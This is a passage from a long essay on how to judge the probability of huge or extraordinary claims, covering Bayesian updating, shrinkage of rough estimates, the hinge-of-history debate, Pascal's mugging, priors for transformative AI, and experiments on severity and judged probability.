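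Suppose that 1 in 1,000 huge claims and 1 in 10 modest ones are true, and that both kinds come with evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The evidence raises the odds of a huge claim from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2 per cent. It raises the odds of a modest claim from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of about 69 per cent. A listener can therefore apply the same standard to both claims and still believe the modest one and doubt the huge one.

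More evidence can still make the huge claim likely. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same likelihood ratio raises its probability from 2 per cent to about 29 per cent, and a third raises it to about 89 per cent. Ten people who repeat the same rumour add much less, because their reports are not independent.

Selecting the highest estimate can mislead people even when every estimate is honest. Suppose 20 charities would each save 10 lives with a donation. Analysts estimate the number for each one separately, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5 lives. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 19 on average, so a donor who picks that charity should expect it to save fewer lives than estimated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses its effect on charitable giving. Likewise,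 if 20 careful people estimate the damage from a future flood and a newspaper prints only the worst figure, that figure is probably too high.

The argument applies only when a filter favours large claims, and its strength depends on the source. An astronomical agency that publishes a list of every asteroid it tracks is not selecting the frightening ones. Filters can also favour reassuring claims, as when a company discourages its engineers from reporting faults. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented. Few people have counted how many huge claims of a given kind came true, so a listener who feels sure of such a number should ask where it came from.

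### Rough estimates need a larger correction

An honest estimate that nobody has selected can still be too extreme simply because it is rough. Karnofsky made this argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He was answering donors who multiplied several guesses about how much good a charity does and took the product at face value.

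His simplest illustration is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by their reviews. The site treats every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so that a new beer can't top the list with a few enthusiastic reviews. Three five-star reviews give a beer a score of only 3.97, while a hundred give it 4.88. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls an estimate towards the average. The pull is strongest when there is little evidence.

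Estimates of a charity's effects do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general formula, which Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out for the post. It assumes that both the prior and the errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

adjusted estimate = (μ/σ² + X/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, X is the new estimate, and s is the standard deviation of its error. The result is an average of the prior mean and the new estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise.

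Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that an action is worth 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate adjusted for the prior is 9.9. If the error's standard deviation is 1, the adjusted estimate is 5. If it is 10, the adjusted estimate is about 0.1, which is close to the prior mean.

Karnofsky then supposes that the error grows along with the claim, so that an estimate of X has an error of X. The formula becomes

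adjusted estimate = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 10 now shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the bigger claim gets the smaller value. Karnofsky used this result to answer Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about threats of enormous harm that come with no evidence. He also used it to criticise people who discount every estimate by the same fraction. Someone who assumes a 99.99 per cent chance that an estimate is worthless still values the action at a ten-thousandth of the estimate, which grows without limit as the estimate grows.

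This is the best theoretical support for an extreme form of the consequence heuristic, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the error grows with the claim. If the error stays at 1, a claim of 100 shrinks only to 50, so an estimate of a huge effect can stay large after the correction if the evidence is good. It can also stay large if many weak estimates with independent errors support it. Averaging a hundred such estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, reduces the error to 1 and raises the adjusted figure from 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

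The other assumption is that the prior is a bell curve. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior but argued that in cases like Pascal's mugging the right prior is neither normal nor log-normal (a bell curve for the logarithm of the quantity). Karnofsky replied that he found these curves more reasonable for such cases than Ord did, and that most of his argument did not depend on them.

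The choice of prior matters a great deal for large events. With a normal prior, the chance of a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 10^23. Under a power law like the one for wars, an event ten times larger is only a few times rarer. The typical war killed about 7,900 soldiers, according to Clauset and colleagues, and a bell curve around that figure would make the Second World War practically impossible. Ord's objection is therefore strong wherever the record looks like the one for wars. Weak evidence still deserves less weight there, but the formula exaggerates how fast the discount should grow.

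Shrinkage also works in both directions. Ord noted that he would raise an estimate that fell below the average. If a rough calculation gives a disaster a one-in-a-billion chance, that is also an extreme estimate based on weak evidence, and it should be raised towards the prior. People who use the consequence heuristic usually correct only the estimates that alarm them.

### When a known mechanism replaces the size

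In all these reasons, size stands in for something the forecaster does not know. If the forecaster has good enough information, learning how large the event would be does not change the probability. Statisticians then say that the information screens off size.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a clear example. It is about 60 metres wide, and according to the European Space Agency's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon*, an asteroid of that size hits the Earth only once every few thousand years. If that means every 3,000 years, the chance of such an impact on any given day is about one in a million. But soon after astronomers discovered the asteroid in December 2024, they found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

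They worked this out by calculating all the orbits that fitted their observations and checking what share led to an impact, without using the size-frequency law. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes how more observations narrowed the range of orbits, which at first raised the share that hit the Earth. The chance of impact reached 2.8 per cent on 18 February 2025, roughly 30,000 times the figure for an ordinary day. Within a week, further observations had cut it to 0.001 per cent.

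Lowering the 2.8 per cent estimate on 18 February because impacts of that size are rare would have been a mistake. The asteroid's path does not depend on how much damage it would do, and astronomers already knew roughly where it was going. Better measurements of the path later lowered the estimate, and also ruled out a remaining 4 per cent chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that, based on James Webb Space Telescope observations, it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800.

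Few mechanisms are as well understood as gravity. Clauset and colleagues have a model of escalation that reproduces the sizes of past wars, but when they used it to forecast how large ongoing civil wars would become, the range of answers was enormous. Although escalation explains why war sizes follow a power law, it can't be used to predict which war will become the next huge one, so the record of past sizes remains useful.

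Many cases lie between asteroids and wars. Suppose an engineer's model gives a dam a 30 per cent chance of failing this year, while dams of that kind fail once in 1,000 years. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is sound, and the base rate applies when it is not, the overall chance is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 0.1% ≈ 27%

The base rate lowers the answer only slightly. It would matter much more if the model had a 10 per cent chance of being sound, since the overall figure would then be about 3 per cent. A critic who wants to rely on the base rate therefore has to find a fault in the model, and the number of people living below the dam does not show one.

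### Counting the same doubt twice

The arguments from frequency, steps, selection and roughness overlap, so a forecaster who applies all of them may count the same doubt several times. Suppose 1 in 1,000 startups becomes a giant company. The others fall short because they cannot build the product, find investors, attract customers or beat competitors. A sceptic might start from 1 in 1,000, list ten such obstacles, give a startup an 80 per cent chance of getting past each, and multiply. The result, about 1 in 9,000, is too low because the 1 in 1,000 figure already includes only the companies that got past every obstacle.

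The same thing can happen with selection. If the 1 in 1,000 comes from counting the promises that founders make to investors, it already allows for exaggeration, and a listener who lowers it again for that reason counts the exaggeration twice. It is safer to first write down what the base rate includes, then adjust only for how this case differs from the rest.

Once a forecaster has fully adjusted a probability for uncertainty, remaining doubt about the reasoning behind it does not make the event less likely, though some people think it calls for a further discount. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people deciding whether to act on an adjusted probability should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it. This can be good advice about acting, because they often gain by investigating further before spending money. But if 50 per cent is the best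 estimate after every adjustment, the forecaster should go on saying 50 per cent while looking for better evidence.

### Extraordinary claims and a low bar for danger

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The philosopher David Hume set a similar standard in a 1748 essay on miracles. He thought people should believe a witness to a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the witness to be wrong.

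Under Bayes' rule, evidence makes a claim more likely true than false only if its likelihood ratio is larger than the prior odds against the claim. If the prior odds for a claim are 1 to 999, the ratio must be above 999.

Evidence can be that strong without looking remarkable. The chance that a lottery draws one particular set of six numbers may be 1 in 14 million, but people rightly believe the newspaper that prints the result. Even if the paper misprints one result in a hundred, a misprint is very unlikely to show exactly those six numbers. The likelihood ratio is therefore over a billion.

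"Extraordinary" in Sagan's saying has to mean improbable given what people already know. A huge event may be improbable for one of the reasons above, and then it needs stronger evidence. If the event is not improbable, as with a general election that the law requires, its size is no reason to require stronger evidence.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues for a seemingly opposite rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, but the rule applies to any danger.

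One of Price's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather, and the day before the launch they argued for hours for a delay. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the later inquiry that its target was no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

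A 1 in 100 risk was not enough reason to believe that a shuttle was going to explode, because evidence that leaves a 99 per cent chance of safety does not meet Hume's standard for belief. But that risk was a thousand times higher than management's own target. Under Price's rule, which is about when to act on a risk, the engineers did not have to show that a disaster was likely in order to justify a delay.

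The two standards are compatible because they set different thresholds. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L. For someone who wants to minimise expected losses, the precaution is worth taking when

p > C/L

where p is the probability of the loss. If the precaution costs $1 million and the loss would be $1 billion, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. If the loss would be $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 in a million. Increasing L lowers the bar for acting, but it does not change p. The huge claim that ended up at 2 per cent in the example about selection is probably false, but if it were a warning of a trillion-dollar loss, it would be 20,000 times above the threshold.

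Price notes that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction. He therefore thinks people who want to dismiss such a risk have a much heavier burden of proof than those who want it taken seriously.

That is right for listening to a warning or funding research into it, since both take few resources. A more expensive precaution needs a higher probability of disaster to justify it. Delaying a shuttle launch until the weather warms up is far less expensive than cancelling the space programme, so the same estimate of risk can justify the delay but not the cancellation. Price's rule also needs some limit when the stakes become enormous, because otherwise any stranger could demand attention by describing a large enough disaster.

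Hume's standard also applies to people who dismiss a danger. The claim that a risk is below 1 in 10 million is extreme, so the argument for it has to be very reliable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 1 in 100 if it did. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the level the argument seemed to establish. Ord had published a paper on this sort of adjustment. In the discussion below the GiveWell post, Karnofsky objected that the adjustment can make an aggressive claim look cautious, because a disputed estimate can largely determine the answer even after a generous allowance for error. In this example the answer depends on the 1 in 100, so anyone who uses that figure needs a base rate or a known mechanism to support it.

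## Is it improbable that we live at an exceptional moment?

Forecasters can look up how often wars or asteroid impacts of a given size have happened, but they have no such record for an event that would decide the future of humanity. Some philosophers therefore count the moments when it could happen. Only one century can be the most important in history, and there may be millions of centuries, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were this one. This is the most developed form of the consequence heuristic, and people who have studied it disagree enormously about how improbable the coincidence is.

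### The most influential people ever

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought new technology made the next few centuries humanity's most dangerous, and that our descendants could later spread through the galaxy.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that people alive today are quite unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that survives and spreads to the stars. He was advising people who want to do as much good as possible and must choose between spending their money now and saving it for later, so he measured influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount directly.

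His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, which tells people to start by reasoning as if they were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. If *m* people out of *n* have some property, then

P(I have the property) = *m*/*n*

Before we know anything else about them, a person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there. If humanity settles one in every thousand stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be yet to live. A person's chance of being among the million most influential is then 10^6/10^24, or one in a million trillion. If only 100 trillion people are yet to live, the chance is one in 100 million.

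As with a lottery result, people rightly believe the order of a shuffled pack of cards when they see it, although any particular order has a probability of about 1 in 10^68. But if the cards are in perfect sequence, people should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when there is a plausible rival explanation of this kind. He thinks the claim that one's own time is the most important is fishy, because people who reason badly would often conclude the same. They see current events more clearly than past or future ones, and some of them want others to worry more about extinction. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

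Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and a ratio of 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide evidence millions of times stronger than a good trial does.

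An earlier version of MacAskill's argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), estimates the strength of the evidence differently. Suppose that people in the most influential century would certainly see signs of it, and that people in 1 out of every 100 other centuries would see equally convincing signs. MacAskill thought 1 in 100 was if anything too low, since the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars could all have looked decisive. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100, which raises his prior for a single century from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he said felt "very made-up".

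### Early people and the choice of prior

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord agreed that the evidence probably could not overcome MacAskill's prior, but he thought the prior was wrong. It gives a century millions of years from now the same chance of being the most influential as this one. But extinction and a permanent seizure of power can each happen only once, so an early event prevents later ones. If such an event had a 1 per cent chance of happening in each century until it occurred, it would have a 1 per cent chance of coming in the first century and a less than 0.01 per cent chance of coming in the 500th.

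Since nobody knows the real chance per century, Ord used Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* periods, and every possible rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, then

P(it happens in the next period) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next one is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives, because a century with more people contains more of human history. He estimated that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now. That gives the coming century a chance of about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent under a slightly different assumption about the rates.

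Two people who agree about all the evidence can still reach very different conclusions if they start with different priors. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 0.1 per cent, but it raises a prior of 5 per cent to 84 per cent.

MacAskill replied that he felt "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". Under Laplace's rule, the first human would have put their chance of being the strongest person ever at 50 per cent, even if billions more were sure to follow. If only three people were ever going to live, the rule's chances for the first, second and third would add up to three quarters rather than one, although one of them has to be the strongest. The answer also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first farmers or the first mammals.

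Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength. He meant it for events that rule out later ones, or for cases where nobody knows how many people there will be. Ord estimated the chance that something decisive happens this century, while MacAskill estimated the chance that people today are the best placed to influence the future. Something decisive could happen without anyone being able to influence it. But the century in which humanity ended would be a strong candidate for the most influential, so Ord argued that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century, which he also found suspicious.

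The trouble comes partly from how MacAskill stated the claim, according to Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. Parfit thought humanity's survival was in doubt, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives for a very long time. Anyone who knew that this version was true would have no reason to try to prevent extinction this century. If the length of the future is uncertain, the self-sampling assumption gives a prior of

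E(1/*N*), not 1/E(*N*)

*N* is the number of people living now or later, in millions, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people Mogensen counts as alive today are the last, and a 90 per cent chance that there will be a trillion trillion more. Then 1/E(*N*) is about one in a million trillion. But the short future alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to E(1/*N*), making E(1/*N*) more than 10 trillion times larger than 1/E(*N*).

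That probability is still small, but mostly because the question is about one million people out of 7.7 billion. If the question is instead whether the present generation is the most influential of those still to come, the short future adds the full 10 per cent to the probability.

MacAskill has a fair answer to part of this. Parfit and others seem to think it quite possible both that humanity has a vast future and that people today are decisive, so MacAskill can ask how probable the two are together. But a low probability for the combination does not show which part is false, so someone persuaded by his argument could conclude either that the present is nothing special or that humanity will not have a vast future.

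Random sampling can even support the second conclusion, that the future is probably short. If a trillion trillion people will live, a randomly chosen person would almost never be among the first 100 billion or so, as people today would be. This is the basis of the "doomsday argument". MacAskill avoids its conclusion by adding an assumption that favours worlds with more people. Anyone who uses random sampling to dismiss a forecast of extinction therefore has to defend that assumption too.

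MacAskill also accepts that the present is unusual in ways that matter. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach them all. The economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. After 10,000 years of 2 per cent annual growth, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth brings more inventions per century, and so a greater chance of a dangerous one. He thinks someone who gives even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should give at least 10 per cent to the 10,000 years around now. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 for each, a hundred times his original prior.

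His other argument is that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had never heard of most of the risks that people now try to reduce. People in the future will probably know more than we do, so they may make better use of the money. Mogensen points out that if influence has been growing, the present is more influential than the whole of the past, which is also improbable under random sampling. The prospect of better-informed successors is a reason to save money, but it doesn't make a catastrophe this century less likely.

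### A penalty that grows with the stakes

A similar prior had already appeared in answers to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky described in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In one version, a stranger asks for five dollars and promises in return to save 3↑↑↑3 people, using powers from outside the universe. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with that many threes.

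The stranger is almost certainly lying. But the usual formal versions of Occam's razor base a claim's prior probability on the length of its shortest description, and this claim fits in one sentence. A slightly longer sentence can describe a vastly larger number of people, so multiplying the probability by the number of lives apparently favors handing over the money.

Hanson suggested lowering the prior for another reason. If one person decides the fate of *N* others, then only about one person in *N* can be in that position. The prior of being that person should therefore fall as 1/*N*, a reduction known as the leverage penalty. The expected number of lives saved is then

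*N* × 1/*N* = 1

however large *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This has the same effect as halving a probability whenever the stakes double, but Hanson had a reason for it, and it is much the same reason as MacAskill's.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that someone with a small enough prior would have to ignore almost any evidence. Suppose the stranger promises to save 10^100 lives, snaps their fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Even if this is a trillion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth than when they are not, the probability that they are telling the truth only rises from 1 in 10^100 to 1 in 10^88. Likewise, if physicists ran a careful experiment and found that humanity could have an enormous number of descendants, a person with this kind of prior would have to reject the result because of what it implied.

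Evidence can still affect what people do under the leverage penalty. After the silhouette appears, the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a trillion, so the listener should pay despite remaining practically certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky found this state of mind odd but could not think of a better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising way to justify refusing to pay is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that a prior that shrinks with the stakes can still make some long-shot gambles worth taking.

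The leverage penalty applies to claims about who can change an outcome. It is a good reason to doubt a fundraiser who says that your donation will save trillions of people. It does not make the disaster the donation is meant to prevent less likely, because most people who hear a forecast of that disaster can do almost nothing about it and so have no unusual leverage to explain. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth is the same for an engineer who could deflect it as for everyone else.

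### The burden of proof for transformative AI

In 2021 Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30 per cent chance that this is the most important century, mainly because of AI. He took the "too wild" reaction to mean that the forecast looks very unlikely from some salient perspective, which is often oversimplified but still relevant. For example, someone who hears that college will be obsolete in ten years thinks of the hundreds of years in which it was not. Karnofsky then looked for the reference classes that counted most heavily against his own claim.

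If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it will span tens of millions of centuries, and the prior for any one of them being exceptional is below 1 in 10,000,000. If humanity's future is only about as long as its past, the prior is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, depending on when humans began. Karnofsky then asked a narrower question instead, about when humanity will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Expecting this within 100,000 years, or giving it a 10 per cent chance within 10,000, implies a chance of about 1 in 1,000 for an average century.

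To reach 15 per cent, a forecaster needs a likelihood ratio of nearly 2 million if the prior is 1 in 10,000,000, but under 200 if it is 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky accepts that even the smaller ratio is a real burden of proof. But people who doubt that anyone will ever settle the galaxy have no reason to accept the 1 in 1,000 prior.

He also lists signs that this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and the first programmable electronic computers are less than 100 years old. Such signs are relevant only if they make a decisive event more likely, as rapid invention plausibly does. A record number of eclipses would also make the century unusual, but it would not make such an event more likely.

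Another way to find a prior is to ask how long people have been trying to build transformative AI. Researchers had been at it since about 1956 and had not succeeded by 2021. When Laplace's rule is extended to several years at once, the chance of success within the next *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 65 and *m* = 15, the chance of success by 2036 is 15/81, or about 19 per cent. The chance is this high despite 65 years of failure because the next 15 years would be almost a fifth of all the time spent trying.

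However, the rule's initial estimates are far too high. In 1956 it would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and a 98 per cent chance by 2021. If the first-year chance is set at 1 in 100 instead, the same kind of calculation gives 15/179, or about 8 per cent, by 2036. If it is set at 1 in 1,000, the calculation gives 1.4 per cent.

Tom Davidson wrote a more careful report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky then helped to run. He imagined someone isolated since AI research began who learned each year only how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and whether they had succeeded. Karnofsky reports Davidson's best guess as an 8 per cent chance of success by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

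Davidson also measured effort by researchers' time and by computing power, which makes the starting date matter less. If people had been trying to build AI since civilisation began 10,000 years ago, Laplace's rule applied to years would give only a 0.15 per cent chance of AI by 2036. But much of the research and computing ever done would still fall in the coming decades.

These 2021 forecasts deliberately left out nearly everything known about AI. If the goal is still unmet at the end of 2026, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12 per cent, that it will be met by 2036. The figure has fallen because five more years have passed without success, even though AI systems became far more capable in those years. The 2021 calculations are useful mainly for showing that decades of failure never justified a probability near zero.

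The argument from economic growth depends on how far back the record goes. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while at 30 per cent, which forecasters call explosive growth, it doubles in less than three. The steady growth of the last two centuries, which has recently slowed in rich countries, made Karnofsky especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier. But he thinks this steady period could be a "blip" in a longer acceleration. Another Open Philanthropy report found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

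Growth data from the last two centuries are better than earlier data and describe an economy more like today's. But they begin around the industrial revolution, so they leave out most of the earlier period, when growth was far slower. We can't learn from them alone how often growth moves to a new level.

### Counting years, people or inventions

DeBoer makes a popular version of the argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024). In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that humans do not occupy a privileged place in the universe. DeBoer wants people to assume that they do not live at a privileged time either. If humanity lasts 300,000 years, a life of 100 years covers 0.033 per cent of that time, or 1 part in 3,000 (deBoer mistakenly gives 0.33 per cent). He also suspects that people think their times are important because they want to be important themselves.

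Cosmology supports the Copernican principle less for time than for space. According to *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019), nothing justifies treating our moment as typical the way astronomers treat our location as typical. Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed in 1948 that the universe looks much the same at all times as well as in all places. Their theory failed because the universe changes as it ages, though much more slowly than human societies do.

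Alexander answered in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that the right thing to count depends on the event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so deBoer's method is correct for the largest one in human history. The greatest playwright is equally likely to be any person who has ever lived, and about 7 per cent of those people are alive now. For events that depend on technology, such as nuclear war, Alexander counts technical advances. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false. That was within deBoer's lifetime, and we wouldn't expect such an incident to be as likely in 184,500 BC.

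Measuring technical advances is harder. World output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year during deBoer's lifetime, so two thirds of all growth in dollars happened in that period. If every doubling counts equally, the share is about 20 per cent. A similar calculation with productivity gives 15 per cent, which Alexander takes as the chance that the most important advance so far fell within deBoer's lifetime. Since there have been two changes on the largest scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he doubles this to get about a 30 per cent chance of another one in a lifetime.

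His choice of what to count is convincing, but the 30 per cent figure is much less so. The 15 per cent describes the past, and it applies to the future only if the next lifetime contains a similar share of all advances. DeBoer would dispute that, since he thinks progress slowed sharply about 50 years ago and that plumbing and electricity changed lives far more than the iPhone did. Two revolutions thousands of years apart are also very few cases from which to estimate a rate.

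Alexander is more careful about the end of the world. If it happened tomorrow, about 7 per cent of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes. Alexander points out that this figure shows how surprised people should be if the world ends, not how likely it is to end. He says he does not know how to calculate that likelihood properly, but guesses that it might also be around 7 per cent.

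### What counting can settle

The starting probabilities in these debates range from one in a million trillion to nearly one in five:

| What the forecaster counts | The claim | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion trillion future people | Someone alive now is among the million most influential | 1 in a million trillion |
| Centuries in a civilisation lasting billions of years | This century is the most important | Below 1 in 10 million |
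| Years in 300,000 years of human history | The largest asteroid strike falls within a given 100-year life | 1 in 3,000 |
| Centuries until humanity starts to settle the galaxy | It starts this century | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Human lives so far | A decisive event that has never happened comes this century | 2.5 to 5 per cent |
| Years, researchers and computing power spent on AI | Transformative AI arrives by 2036, as seen in 2021 | 8 per cent |
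| Years spent on AI, with Laplace's rule | The same | 19 per cent |

Most of these figures do not contradict each other, because they estimate different things. A sceptic who uses one of the lowest to dismiss a forecast about AI has to show that it applies to the event being forecast. For example, a machine could become able to do scientific research even if nobody alive today is among the million most influential people in history.

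Knowing what would cause an event also helps forecasters choose a reference class. Asteroid impacts don't depend on what people do, so years are the right thing to count. New technology comes from people's work, so the amount of research matters more than the number of centuries. When forecasters know little about the cause, they may not be able to tell which reference class is right.

They can then give some weight to each prior. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that the right prior for a decisive event this century is 1 in 100,000, and gives Ord's figure of 5 per cent a 10 per cent chance. The average is about 0.5 per cent, nearly all of it from Ord's figure. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise it to about a third. As Ord pointed out, the argument against an exceptional century works only for people who are almost certain of the lower prior. But a generous prior dominates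 the average even if little supports it. Laplace's rule, which would have made AI by 2021 almost certain, deserves less weight for that reason.

Priors of this kind count most against people who rely only on a sense that their own time is momentous, since people in many periods could have felt the same. They matter much less once there is specific evidence. A reader of deBoer, thinking of nuclear weapons, compared his argument to reassuring an airline passenger that only one flight in ten million crashes when a wing has just come off. The accident rate is no longer reassuring at that point, though it is still a reason to check that the wing has really come off.

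## What experiments show about severity, strangeness and judged probability

If people generally follow the consequence heuristic, they should rate a terrible outcome as less likely than a mild one when the evidence for both is the same. Psychologists who have tested this usually find that people rate the terrible outcome as more likely, though only by a few percentage points. The evidence on strangeness supports the absurdity heuristic better, but much of it comes from studies of young children.

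### Terrible outcomes seem slightly more likely

Real events are a poor test of whether severity affects judged probability, because terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones and people tend to overestimate the chance of any rare event. Radiographers in one analysis overestimated the chance that a lesion was a malignant tumour, and weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe weather. Either severity or rarity might explain these errors.

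Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, used an imaginary orchard to separate the two. Online volunteers saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count quickly. The cells represented apple trees, some bearing good fruit and some bad. The volunteers estimated the chance that a farmer's young daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and the other that they were merely sour. Both groups saw the same three grids, in which bad trees made up less than 5 per cent, half, or more than 90 per cent of the total.

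The volunteers gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous, and the researchers found the same in two further experiments. Harris then tried a story about a bomber that is short of fuel and has to drop its bomb, which will land either harmlessly in a river or on the ground beside it. Here it made no difference whether the ground was a crowded city or empty fields. The test statistics imply these average differences:

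| Story | People analysed | What differed between groups | Difference in estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | About 5 points higher for poison |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | About 3 points higher for poison |
| Orchard, new colours and proportions | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | About 3 points higher for poison |
| Bomber | 61 | City or empty fields | None detected |
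| Bomber, with a grid over the map | 110 | City or empty fields | None detected |
| Orchard, poisonous apples only | 192 | Whether the farmer could still act | About 3 points higher if he could |
| Debris from training flights | 205 | Town or wasteland, and whether the air force had a choice of site | Higher for the town, but only if it had a choice |

The researchers explain the pattern by the consequences of a wrong estimate. If the farmer can still keep his daughter out of the orchard, an estimate that is too low could lead to her death, while one that is too high leads only to an unnecessary fence. Someone who is unsure whether the figure is 45 or 55 per cent therefore has a reason to report the higher one. Nobody can do anything about the bomb, so there is no reason to raise or lower that estimate.

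The last two experiments in the table tested this explanation. In the orchard experiment, volunteers gave higher estimates if they read that the farmer wanted their help deciding whether to put up an electric fence than if they read that he had run out of options. The training-flight experiment provides weaker support. Severity had a significant effect only when the air force could choose the site, but the effects with and without a choice did not differ significantly from each other.

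On this account, people confuse how likely an event is with how much to prepare for it. This implies that they will also lower their estimates when a false alarm would hurt them more than a missed danger. An official who would have to pay for an evacuation, or a forecaster who fears ridicule, might then behave as the consequence heuristic describes. None of these experiments tested that case.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, proposed a different reason why high stakes might raise estimates. People with something at stake become aroused, and may mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. Vosgerau reported four supporting studies, including one with football fans, and found the effect for both welcome and unwelcome events. If this were right, people would overestimate the probability of almost any momentous event. But Laura de Molière and Adam Harris reported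 in 2016 that they could not replicate Vosgerau's results, and that the pooled data favoured no effect. The orchard experiments are therefore better evidence that severity can raise an estimate.

### Wishful thinking about unwelcome outcomes

Some experiments find that people underestimate how likely bad outcomes are. In 1965 Dean Pruitt and Robert Hoge showed people 24 flashes from two lights and asked how likely a particular light was to flash next. The participants stood to win or lose up to 50 cents if it did, and they rated the flash as less likely the more they would lose. This may only be because they doubted that an experimenter would take their money.

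Newer evidence is harder to explain away. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann and colleagues asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. People were worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock or loss. The effect was stronger when the patterns were hard to tell apart, and it did not fade over repeated trials.

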